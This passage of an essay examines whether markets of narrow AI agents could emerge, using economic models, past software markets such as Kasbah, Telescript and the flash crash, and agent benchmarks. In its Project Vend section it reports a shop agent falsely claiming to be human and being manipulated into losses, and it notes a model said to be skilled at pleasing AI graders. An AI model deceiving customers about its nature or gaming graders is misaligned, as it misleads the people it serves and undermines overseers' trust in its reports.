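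The general agents might also coordinate better, because they could all be copies of one model. Suppose their coordination is 0.95, the narrow agents' is 0.75, and both kinds can form firms of the best size. By the economic model's formula, the general agents produce about 1.66 times as much for the same competence, so they need less skill to outcompete the narrow agents.

| How skills combine | Both kinds coordinate at 0.75 | General agents coordinate at 0.95 |
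|---|---|---|
| The firm averages all its agents' skills | *g* > 5*c* | *g* > 3.0*c* |
| Each agent divides its time between tasks | *g* > 9*c* | *g* > 5.4*c* |

The number of trades also matters when skills are averaged. If a job needs ten trades instead of two, and each narrow agent scores 9 in its own trade and 1 in the others, the average skill is only 1.8, so with equal coordination the general agent wins when *g* > 1.8*c*. If the agents divide their time instead, the threshold stays at 9*c*, because each specialist works only in its own trade.

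All these comparisons put the narrow agents inside one firm. In an agent market, the coder and the writer would have different owners and would lose some output to transaction costs. A loss of 20% would lower the threshold from 9*c* to 7.2*c*. A narrow agent also depends more on the market than a general agent, which could start earning with its first customer. An agent with no writing skill would have a competence of zero on its own, so it could not earn anything from this kind of work until it found a partner.

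The value of *c* in practice is hard to estimate. In the legal test by Fireworks AI, the frontier model cost about eleven times as much as the fine-tuned one for almost the same result. If *c* were 11, a general agent in the example would need a skill of 55 even under the lower of the two equal-coordination thresholds, which is unattainable when the best specialist has 9. But the fine-tuned model was built on a broad one, and small general models are cheap too. If the general agent were a small model of this kind, *c* could be close to 1 or even below it.

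Imas and colleagues give an example in which a general system does not replace specialists. Their "minimal AGI" has the competence and coordination of the average person working alone. Its competence is about 1.7, while a balanced team of human specialists scores 5, so all the specialists keep their jobs. The specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 because the AI increases output and lowers prices. Minimal AGI is much weaker than general AI in the full sense, but the example shows how a team of specialists could outperform a general system, in which case the system's arrival would not shut narrow agents out of the market.

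### When one firm replaces the market

The best firm size is very sensitive to coordination when *y\** is close to 1. It is 6 at a coordination of 0.75, 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

Imas and colleagues prove that this threshold determines how a large market is organised. If the AI's coordination is below 1, a growing industry adds more firms of limited size, and each firm's share of output shrinks towards zero. If coordination is above 1, almost all output becomes concentrated in a firm as large as the market, because doubling a very large firm's output then less than doubles its cost. Splitting such a firm into two equal halves would raise the cost of the same output by about 3% at a coordination of 1.05, and by about 30% at 1.6. When firms sell the same product, even a 3% cost advantage may be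 enough for one firm to undercut all the others.

A market of agents therefore needs specialists to coordinate well enough that dividing a job between them doesn't waste too much output. But if agents under one owner work together extremely well, there is no reason to have several owners. Cooperation is likely to be harder between agents with different owners than between copies that belong to the same firm, because the copies can share their complete working state and pursue one objective, while a supplier's agent has reasons to keep its costs and methods secret. Better coordination could therefore help large firms more than it helps trade between small ones.

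AI teams are still far from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.48 and 0.68 for the exponent that governs how an AI team's output grows with its size. Even beyond the threshold, a giant firm has an advantage only where demand is large enough. In the paper's example of superintelligent AI, one firm supplies the large market while human specialists still work in a small one. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that regulation, limited computing capacity and competition between AI providers could also prevent a single firm from taking over.

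Small markets may protect narrow agents less than they protect people. The human specialists in the example stay employed partly by accepting lower pay, but a narrow agent can't charge less than its computing costs for long. Because anyone can rent another copy of it, competition should push its price down towards those costs, leaving little profit for an agent that has to pay for its own expansion. An owner with private data that nobody can copy would be better protected.

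Early evidence on firm size is hard to interpret. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups. They consider this consistent with their model, in which AI that is highly competent but coordinates poorly leads to smaller firms. However, a firm's size in the model includes its agents, while the 25% figure counts only people, so a startup with six employees and two hundred agents is not obviously small by the model's measure. Imas and colleagues call for data that counts both people and agents.

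### RAND's model of growth

Sytsma's model for RAND leaves out firms and looks at the whole economy. Its main equation for Agent World is:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × [*A* × (*H* + ω*N*)]^0.65

Here *Y* is output, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of agents. Each agent counts as ω human workers, and Sytsma varies ω from 1 to 10. In Tool World, *N* is zero, and AI raises output only by making human researchers more productive.

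Adding *H* and ω*N* means that agents are perfect substitutes for people. If ω is 1, a million more agents add as much to production as a million more people would, whatever the work is. Because agents, unlike people, are not scarce, the supply of labour can grow much faster than the population.

Sytsma varies χ, the factor that converts computing hardware into agents, from 0.00001 to 0.01, so one agent needs between 100 and 100,000 units of computing. Society invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in computing each year, and the price of computing falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level.

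The replication feedback makes χ rise after the takeoff year in proportion to (2025 price / current price)^η, with η between 0.1 and 1. If the price of computing falls 15% a year for ten years, it ends at about a fifth of its starting level. Each unit of computing then supports about five times as many agents if η is 1, but only 18% more if η is 0.1. Firms can also buy more computing for the same money, which further increases the number of agents.

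Replication in this model only means that firms deploy more agents. The feedback would be the same if employees launched every new agent by hand, so the model provides no evidence that agents would copy themselves.

Agents also do research in Agent World, where each is equivalent to between 1 and 20 human researchers. More research raises *A*, although new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Growth rises only slightly when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but when they make up 90% or more, Agent World's annual growth is at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045.

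Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with different values for the uncertain parameters. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year and an average of 3.8. The average is higher because growth exploded in a small number of simulations, producing differences of more than 10 points a year. In about 2% of simulations, Agent World grew slightly more slowly, usually because it had too little computing power and its agents were inefficient.

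Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth difference from the parameters, then measured each parameter's influence by shuffling its values and checking how much less accurate the predictions became. The most influential was χ, the conversion from computing to agents. Investment in computing and the agents' productivity as researchers also mattered a good deal. Sytsma classes χ as highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind it, and its range covers a factor of 1,000.

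### If the agents are narrow

Narrow agents might improve χ. If a bookkeeping agent needed a tenth as much computing power as a general agent, the same hardware could run ten times as many agents.

But the plus sign would no longer be justified, because bookkeeping agents can replace only bookkeepers, and after a certain point there is no bookkeeping left for another agent to do. Suppose an economy needs two tasks in equal measure, people do both equally well, and narrow agents then become available in unlimited numbers for one of them. With Sytsma's plus sign, output could grow without limit. With the harmonic mean from Imas and colleagues, it can at most double if the same people keep doing the other task, and at most quadruple if everyone moves to that task.

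The assumptions about research would fail too. The simulations with the largest gains assume that agents do nearly all the research, including choosing problems and interpreting unexpected results. Narrow agents could run experiments or search the literature, but people would still have to do the rest, as they do in Tool World. Sytsma acknowledges that assuming perfect substitution may overstate growth, since it ignores the costs of coordinating agents and the ways people and AI depend on each other. Studies have found that current AI often complements human workers, which Sytsma considers more consistent with Tool World.

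An economy of narrow agents would therefore probably grow more slowly than Agent World, and perhaps not much faster than Tool World. But growth is a poor guide to whether a market for such agents could exist, because agents could take over bookkeeping and buy all their translations from one another without visibly affecting national growth.

Both papers make clear that their models are not forecasts. Imas and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples to illustrate how the model works, and they regard it as an open empirical question whether and when AI coordination will pass 1. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and reliable and that displaced workers find something else to do without much disruption. The median of 2.6 points depends on the parameter ranges Sytsma selected.

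The models are even less informative about timing. Imas and colleagues' model doesn't include calendar dates. In Sytsma's, the takeoff year is an assumption, drawn at random for each simulation, and Agent World has general AI by definition. The simulations therefore can't show whether narrow agents would start to multiply before general AI arrives.

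## Earlier markets run by narrow software

Programs with very narrow abilities have traded with one another for decades, often for large sums and without anyone approving each deal, so this kind of trading does not require general intelligence. But most of it has stayed in a few fields, such as shares and advertising space, and has not spread to work like bookkeeping or translation.

### Contract Net

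*The Contract Net Protocol* (Reid Smith, 1980) described an early way for programs to contract out tasks to each other. A program with a task to hand out becomes its manager and announces it to the others. The announcement briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Other programs rank the announcements they receive and bid for the work that suits them. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. The winner can divide its task and become the manager of the parts.

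Smith's example is a simulated network that maps road traffic. Node 25 can process data but has no sensors, so it broadcasts a request for signals from a certain area. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract to use two of them. Each node chooses the other, so the contract reflects both nodes' criteria. Node 42 looks for the nearest node offering a contract, to keep communication easy, while node 25 looks for a good spread of locations and sensor types.

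Node 42's bid does not include a price. The nodes cooperate on a single problem, so node 42 gains nothing by overstating what its sensors can do, and node 25 doesn't need to pay it. Contract Net therefore reduces only one part of the transaction cost, that of finding a partner. It doesn't help two strangers agree on a price or ensure that each keeps to the terms. The programs also need a common language, and Smith left users the difficult job of deciding what the messages should contain for each kind of work.

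### Miller and Drexler's software market

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed a software market that uses money, in which the owners of a computer's memory and processor charge the programs that use them. (Drexler later proposed comprehensive AI services.) Each program passes its costs on to the programs or people it serves, and can add a royalty for profit. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, proposes auctioning processor time and charging programs rent for memory. A program that needs another to stay available pays it a retainer, and a program that no one will pay for can't cover its rent and loses its memory.

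Programs can then use prices to make decisions that a central scheduler would otherwise have to make. For example, a program should store a result if storing it costs less than recomputing it for each request. If storage costs 2 cents an hour and each computation costs a tenth of a cent, storage is cheaper above 20 requests an hour. When memory becomes more expensive, programs discard the results that people request least.

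The design also deals with self-replication. A common type of scheduler gives every running program an equal turn on the processor, so a program can get more computing power by starting copies of itself, which leaves less for the others. If each copy has to pay for its processor time, copying is worthwhile only when there is enough paid work. Miller and Drexler also imagined programs that detect a hardware shortage and buy more as an investment, or hire people to solve problems that require human insight. The bookkeeping agent does something similar when it rents computing power for a second copy in January.

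They wrote that none of this required artificial intelligence. In laboratory markets, people who could only make and accept bids for abstract tokens had quickly reached the prices that economic theory considers optimal. Spencer Star had run similar auctions between programs that followed simple rules, and the programs did about as well as the people. These results are good evidence that trading takes little intelligence when every item is the same. But someone buying a translation also has to judge its quality, which buyers of identical tokens don't have to do.

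Nobody had built such a system by 1988. Among the reasons Miller and Drexler gave were that accounting and negotiation use more resources than they save in small systems, and that better programming tools had let small teams who trusted each other write larger programs without a market. They expected markets to become more attractive as systems grew. Cloud companies now charge for computing power, but they usually bill a firm, and the programs inside the firm rarely pay each other. Coase's theory would predict this if trading inside the firm costs more than it saves.

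### Kasbah

In the 1990s, researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested an agent market with members of the public. *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, described a website where people created agents to buy and sell goods for them. Chavez and Maes knew of no earlier web service that automated this. In a later version, the owner of a selling agent chose the item, an opening price, a lowest acceptable price and a strategy. An "anxious" agent lowered its price at a steady rate, so halfway through the day it had given up half the gap between its opening and lowest prices. A "greedy" agent followed a cubic curve and had given up only about an eighth by then. Agents could send only two kinds of message, a request for another agent's current price and an offer.

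*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a test of this version with 171 people at a symposium in October 1996. Each participant received three objects and 50 units of play money, and could buy a bottle of wine for 70 units at the end of the day. In six hours they created 625 agents, and 510 of them made a deal. The 82% success rate is somewhat inflated, because the organisers added agents late in the day to distribute leftover goods.

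The agents also needed a lot of supervision. Users changed or deleted agents an average of 6.5 times. When one participant spread a false rumour that everyone would receive a free watch, people rushed to change the prices their agents would pay, and the price of watches plummeted. The agents only followed their price curves, so news could affect prices only through people. The agents also ignored their owners' budgets, so some spent more money than their owners had.

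Chavez and colleagues kept the agents simple because early users were uncomfortable with agents whose behaviour was hard to predict. They concluded that trust limited such agents more than AI technology did. That conclusion was plausible for a market with nine types of goods, but the technology soon limited a broader market.

In February 1998 the lab opened a new version to everyone at MIT, with real goods and real money. *Kasbah@MIT* (Keith Smith, 1998) reports that 719 people joined but completed too few transactions for conclusive results. Trades were rare partly because few people want any particular second-hand book, so most agents had nobody to trade with. The system was also slow, and with several hundred agents running, two of them could take several minutes to complete a deal.

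Another limit was language. Kasbah@MIT handled only books and music, because people describe other goods in too many different ways for the software to match buyers with sellers. Even book titles varied, so the software treated two titles as the same if they were more than 66% alike. Covering more goods would have required a separate form for each type, listing every detail a buyer might care about. Keith Smith expected these forms to be very hard to maintain.

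A modern language model can easily match most such descriptions because it has broad knowledge of words and the things they describe, which Kasbah's agents lacked. The solution to Kasbah's language problem thus came from more general AI, which supports the role-restricted reading of the forecast more than the strict one.

### Telescript

The company General Magic had a more ambitious plan. Its programming language, Telescript, let agents move between computers while running. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes an agent that travels to a ticket shop on a server, meets the agent that runs the shop and buys theatre tickets, then goes to a flower shop and orders roses for the same day. Another agent visits a warehouse and waits for a product to fall to the price its client will pay. It uses at most 90% of its time and computing allowance so that it has enough left to return.

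Telescript had rules for many of the problems that an agent market creates. Every agent carried the identity of the person or organisation it represented and could not hide or falsify it. A permit limited how long an agent could run and how much computing it could use, and the system destroyed any agent that exceeded its limits. If its permit allowed, an agent could create other agents, but it had to share its allowance with them. *Info on Telescript* explains that without secure permits, agents could clone themselves until the machine crashed.

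In the mid-1990s, commercial software with no general ability therefore already had the basic mechanisms to copy itself within a budget. However, the agents had few ways to earn money for more copies because, as White admitted, the electronic marketplace they were meant for did not exist yet.

AT&T launched PersonaLink, a service based on Telescript, in September 1994. Customers used it mainly for messaging from handheld devices. In April 1996, *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (Los Angeles Times) reported that PersonaLink was the only commercial online service using Telescript and had attracted little business. AT&T (1996) announced in July that it would close the service at the end of August as part of a move from private networks to the internet.

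PersonaLink's failure is weak evidence about whether its agents were capable enough, because they could visit only the few computers that ran Telescript. Businesses had little reason to install Telescript until many customers had agents. Meanwhile, a business with a website could reach anyone with a browser. Today's agent payment protocols also need buyers and sellers to adopt them together.

### Securities, advertising and retail prices

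Automated trading has lasted in financial markets. One example is the market for the E-mini, a contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of US shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how it trades. Contracts with the same expiry date are identical and settle in cash. The exchange's computer fills the best-priced orders first, and those at the same price by time of arrival. Traders don't learn who is on the other side of a trade, and they don't need to, because a clearing house stands between them and guarantees payment.

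A trading program therefore decides little except what price to offer, how much to trade and when. It can be extremely good at these decisions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders, the fastest and most active automated firms, bought more than they sold. No person could trade that fast, and the skill has no other use.

Online advertising works in a similar way. When someone opens a web page, an exchange can offer the advertising space to many advertisers' programs, which bid for it in a fraction of a second. People set the budgets and the target audience, and the programs make far more bids than anyone could review. Checking that a person saw an advertisement is harder than checking that it appeared, which is easy, and fraudsters exploit this with programs that imitate readers.

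Repricing software is simpler still. A shop on an online marketplace might set its program to stay one cent below the cheapest competitor, but never to go below cost. These programs interact by reacting to each other's prices, though they do not buy from each other.

Trading and advertising programs come close to forming an agent market, since they have different owners and exchange money without anyone approving each deal. Trading with strangers therefore doesn't require general AI, at least where the market's rules establish trust.

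### When simple programs react to each other

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote, its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If nervous traders then pass contracts back and forth and volume doubles, it tries to sell 3,600, even though nobody new wants to buy. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the program did increase its selling as volume rose.

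It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The firms that normally step in between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb sales on that scale for long. By 2:45 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. The Dow Jones share index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value.

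A simple rule in the exchange's software stopped the fall in the E-mini by pausing trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. But many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

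The fund had made a similar sale once before. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the program used for that sale took price and time into account as well as volume, and that people did some of the trading. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took five hours to sell, or about 250 a minute, compared with more than 2,500 a minute on 6 May. The market was calmer during the earlier sale, so the program's settings may not explain the whole difference in speed.

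None of the programs had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' buying and price changes stayed the same during the crash. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Testing each program separately in a normal market would probably have missed the problem.

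Retail prices can go wrong in the same way. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. One seller kept its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other kept its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1 million after 39 rounds. The fly textbook reached almost $24 million before anyone intervened.

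Smaller price rises are harder to notice. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Profit margins rose at stations that seemed to have adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests the software weakened competition, although the result depends on having identified the right stations. A market of narrow agents could similarly run smoothly for years while its customers paid too much.

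### Why bookkeeping is harder to trade

The markets that lasted have several features in common, and bookkeeping lacks most of them.

| | E-mini contracts | Advertising space | Bookkeeping for a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | Identical contracts | Space in a few standard formats | Work that differs for every client |
| Who sets the terms | The exchange | The exchange | The client, often vaguely |
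| When the result is known | Almost at once | Within seconds | Sometimes months later, in a tax inspection |
| How the buyer checks it | The exchange's records | A count of views, which fraudsters can fake | Partly by whether the accounts balance |

These features remove much of the need for intelligence. People decided in advance what an E-mini contract is, how orders are matched and what happens if a trader can't pay. A program that trades E-minis never has to interpret what the other side meant or check the quality of a contract it bought.

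The forty-cent translation falls in between. It can have a standard price per word and arrive in seconds, but the bookkeeping agent can't read Korean, so it cannot easily tell whether the translation is right. It could pay a second agent to translate the text again and compare the two versions. This would double the price to eighty cents, and the comparison would still miss any mistake both translators made. Figures are easier to check, because the amounts on an invoice should add up to the total.

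Mistakes in services are also harder to undo than mistaken trades. The exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because they had a record of every trade and its price. If a mistranslated clause leads a client to pay the wrong tax, refunding the forty-cent translation fee does not correct the tax return.

People could make more services tradable by defining them more tightly. For example, a provider could charge a fixed price to convert an invoice into ledger entries, and software could check the result against the invoice totals. Narrow agents could trade services like this without understanding much else. But someone has to define each service, and clients will still send requests that don't fit the definition. The agent then has to work out what the client wants, which none of these earlier markets required of its software.

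## Tests of agents doing customers' work without help

A bookkeeping agent with two hundred clients will receive widely varying orders, many of them missing something important. Several recent tests measure how often an agent delivers acceptable work when nobody corrects it during the task.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the test that most closely resembles a customer's order. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed for money. The projects range from building plans to audio editing, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds on a project if most of them think a reasonable client would accept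 its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% by 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%, so one upgrade more than doubled the share of work a client would accept.

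The test leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to judge. It also covers 23 kinds of work, so the average is a poor guide to how well an agent that sells only one of them would do. Scale Labs found that early successes were concentrated in sound effects, logos, report writing and looking up data. An agent that accepted only those orders might do much better than 41%, and one that drew building plans much worse.

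Scale Labs also sorted the failures of the first agents it tested, in 2025, by type. Reviewers found amateurish work in 45.6% of the failed projects, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. Some projects failed in more than one way. A simple program can detect a missing or corrupt file before the customer sees it, but not a poorly designed logo.

### Work that depends on context

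AI did far better on another 2025 test, OpenAI's GDPval, in which human raters preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to a professional's in 47% of cases. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes part of the difference to the instructions, which were detailed in GDPval and often vague in the freelance projects. OpenAI has since made a second version with longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor.

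Even the freelance projects are more self-contained than most jobs, where an employee often has to find out what the task is, who has the file and what the client agreed to last year. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third called APEX-Agents, and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean AI could do a whole digital profession.

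Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Even the newer models that Hong tested fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, and clients have little use for partly completed work such as an unfinished tax return.

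An agent's consistency matters as well as its average accuracy. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reported. Its accuracy over all the attempts could be as low as 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, or as high as 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once. The lower figure might be better for a business, because the owner could learn which questions to turn away, while occasional failures on any question are harder to plan around.

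### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The best models can now finish some tasks that take a person about a working week, but the 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time.

A firm that fails half its clients will not keep them, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more than the 50% horizon. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are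 Wrong*.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard does not address reliability at all. Mythos Preview has 1:1 odds of success on 16-hour tasks and 4:1 odds on tasks a quarter as long. If the odds keep rising in proportion, they would reach 99:1 on tasks 99 times shorter than 16 hours, or roughly ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. If the ten-minute horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach two hours in about thirteen months.

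Results for the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 task set in which only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake and none involves dealing with another agent. An agent that files tax returns and buys translations would face both difficulties.

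The tasks that agents finish reliably at work are much shorter. Naam calculates from Google's and OpenAI's own data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Both figures are for AI research tasks, so a bookkeeping agent might do better.

How long a task takes a person may also be the wrong measure for much of this work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on freelance projects that had taken people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some artwork that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A provider therefore can't use a time horizon to determine which trade its agent is ready for.

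### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose that closing a client's monthly accounts takes 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. With 200 clients, the agent would produce about 128 faulty sets of accounts a month at 95%, and 36 at 99%.

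Now suppose the agent checks each step and redoes it once if the check finds a mistake. Let *p* be the chance of getting a step right and *d* the share of mistakes that the check catches. If the check never rejects good work, the chance that the step ends up right is:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

The first term covers steps that are right the first time. The second covers steps that go wrong, fail the check and are right on the second attempt. With *p* at 95%, checking makes a large difference:

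| Mistakes the check catches | Each step ends up right | All 20 steps are right | Faulty accounts among 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 128 |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% | 83 |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% | 43 |
| All | 99.75% | 95% | 10 |

Extra attempts add little. If the check catches 80% of mistakes, allowing unlimited retries raises the chance of a clean month only from 79% to 81%, because most of the remaining mistakes are ones the check missed. Improving the check is usually a better use of money.

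Bookkeeping already has some good checks. Comparing the books with the bank statement will reveal the error if someone types a $540 invoice as $450, but not if the agent records a family holiday as a business trip.

Retrying also fails when the agent makes the same mistake every time. METR gives an example from 2025, when GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is an argument for a narrow role, because a provider could sell only the tasks the agent always completes, provided it could recognise and refuse other orders before accepting them.

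### When the checker is also an AI

If a person has to check the agents' work, the human workload still grows with every client. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this checking for the Remote Labor Index. It used a leading model as a judge, which opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until its approval rate on older models' work matched that of human reviewers. But the judge was far too lenient on newer work, approving 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human reviewers approved 6.25%. Even if it had approved every project the reviewers approved, about 65% of its approvals would have been wrong.

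One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why checking agents' work is hard. A client wanted a bathroom redesign, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and look around, and operating such software is one of the things agents do worst.

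An AI critic can improve a project without being good enough to decide whether the customer should receive it. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed each project as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out ($50 a project for most models, $150 for Fable 5). The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

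Newer models may make the problem worse in one respect. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but bad at working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, an AI checker could approve more of Astra's work without customers being any happier with it.

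### A shop run by an agent

In Project Vend, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs tested an agent with real customers by letting it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, where staff could buy snacks or ask for special orders. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the experiment up to December of that year.

In the first phase the agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It quoted low prices and unrealistic delivery times without looking anything up, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

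For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could create payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered anything. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. This is the kind of check in the table above, and it required no improvement in the model.

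Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In one business update, Cash miscalculated the revenue still needed to reach a quarterly target of $15,000 by $63.55. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and overlooked many of the same things, so Cash was poorly placed to catch Claudius's mistakes.

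A third agent, Clothius, was more successful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Anthropic attributes this success partly to the clear division of roles.

The improvement is real, but its cause is uncertain because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the experiment, and staff gradually tired of demanding discounts. Wall Street Journal reporters found new ways to get things for free when Anthropic let them try the shop.

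### Real shops and simulated ones

A simulation can separate these causes, because researchers can change the model and keep everything else the same. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, which puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. But a simulation mostly contains the problems its designers thought of. In the real shop, an engineer asked to set the price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

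Newer models are much stronger than the ones in Project Vend, but they still fail at many routine business tasks. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9% when Fable 5.2 came out, according to Hindustan Times. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. The newsletter business that Fable 5.2 planned for Mollick never launched, so the model never had to bargain with customers.

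### Ability, information and permission

A more capable model would have prevented only some of the shop's problems.

| Problem in the shop | What was missing | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling stock below cost | Partly information about what each item had cost | An inventory system that showed the cost |
| Unrealistic prices and delivery dates | The habit of checking first | A compulsory procedure |
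| Unwise discounts and acceptance of false claims | Judgment about customers | Better instructions, but only in part |
| No purchases without a person | Permission to pay | Nothing, as Anthropic kept the restriction |
| Empty shelves | A body | People restocked them |

Anthropic withheld payment access so that a person would check every purchase, and the agents' behaviour suggests this was wise. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed it, and after more confusion announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. An agent this easy to fool could lose a lot of money if it could pay suppliers. In this case, the agents lacked payment access largely because they weren't capable enough to use it safely.

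Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them treat customers like friends. If so, greater intelligence alone may not solve them. A developer might have to train a shopkeeping agent to be willing to disappoint customers, as a credit department routinely does, even though that would be an unusual goal for a general assistant.

Missing information may be a bigger obstacle in bookkeeping. An agent can't know what a client means by "the usual arrangement" if nobody wrote it down. It could ask, as a person would, but the freelance projects leave out work that requires talking to the client, so they are a poor test of how well an agent would handle a vague order.

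### Broad models in narrow roles

The systems that did best in these tests were all broad models. Anthropic used instructions and tools to prepare Claudius and Clothius for their jobs in the shop, and did not train a special model. The leading agents in the July freelance tests ran in general coding programs with access to more than 30 applications. Project Vend is good evidence that restricting an agent's role can help, but it does not show that an agent with narrow abilities could run a shop.

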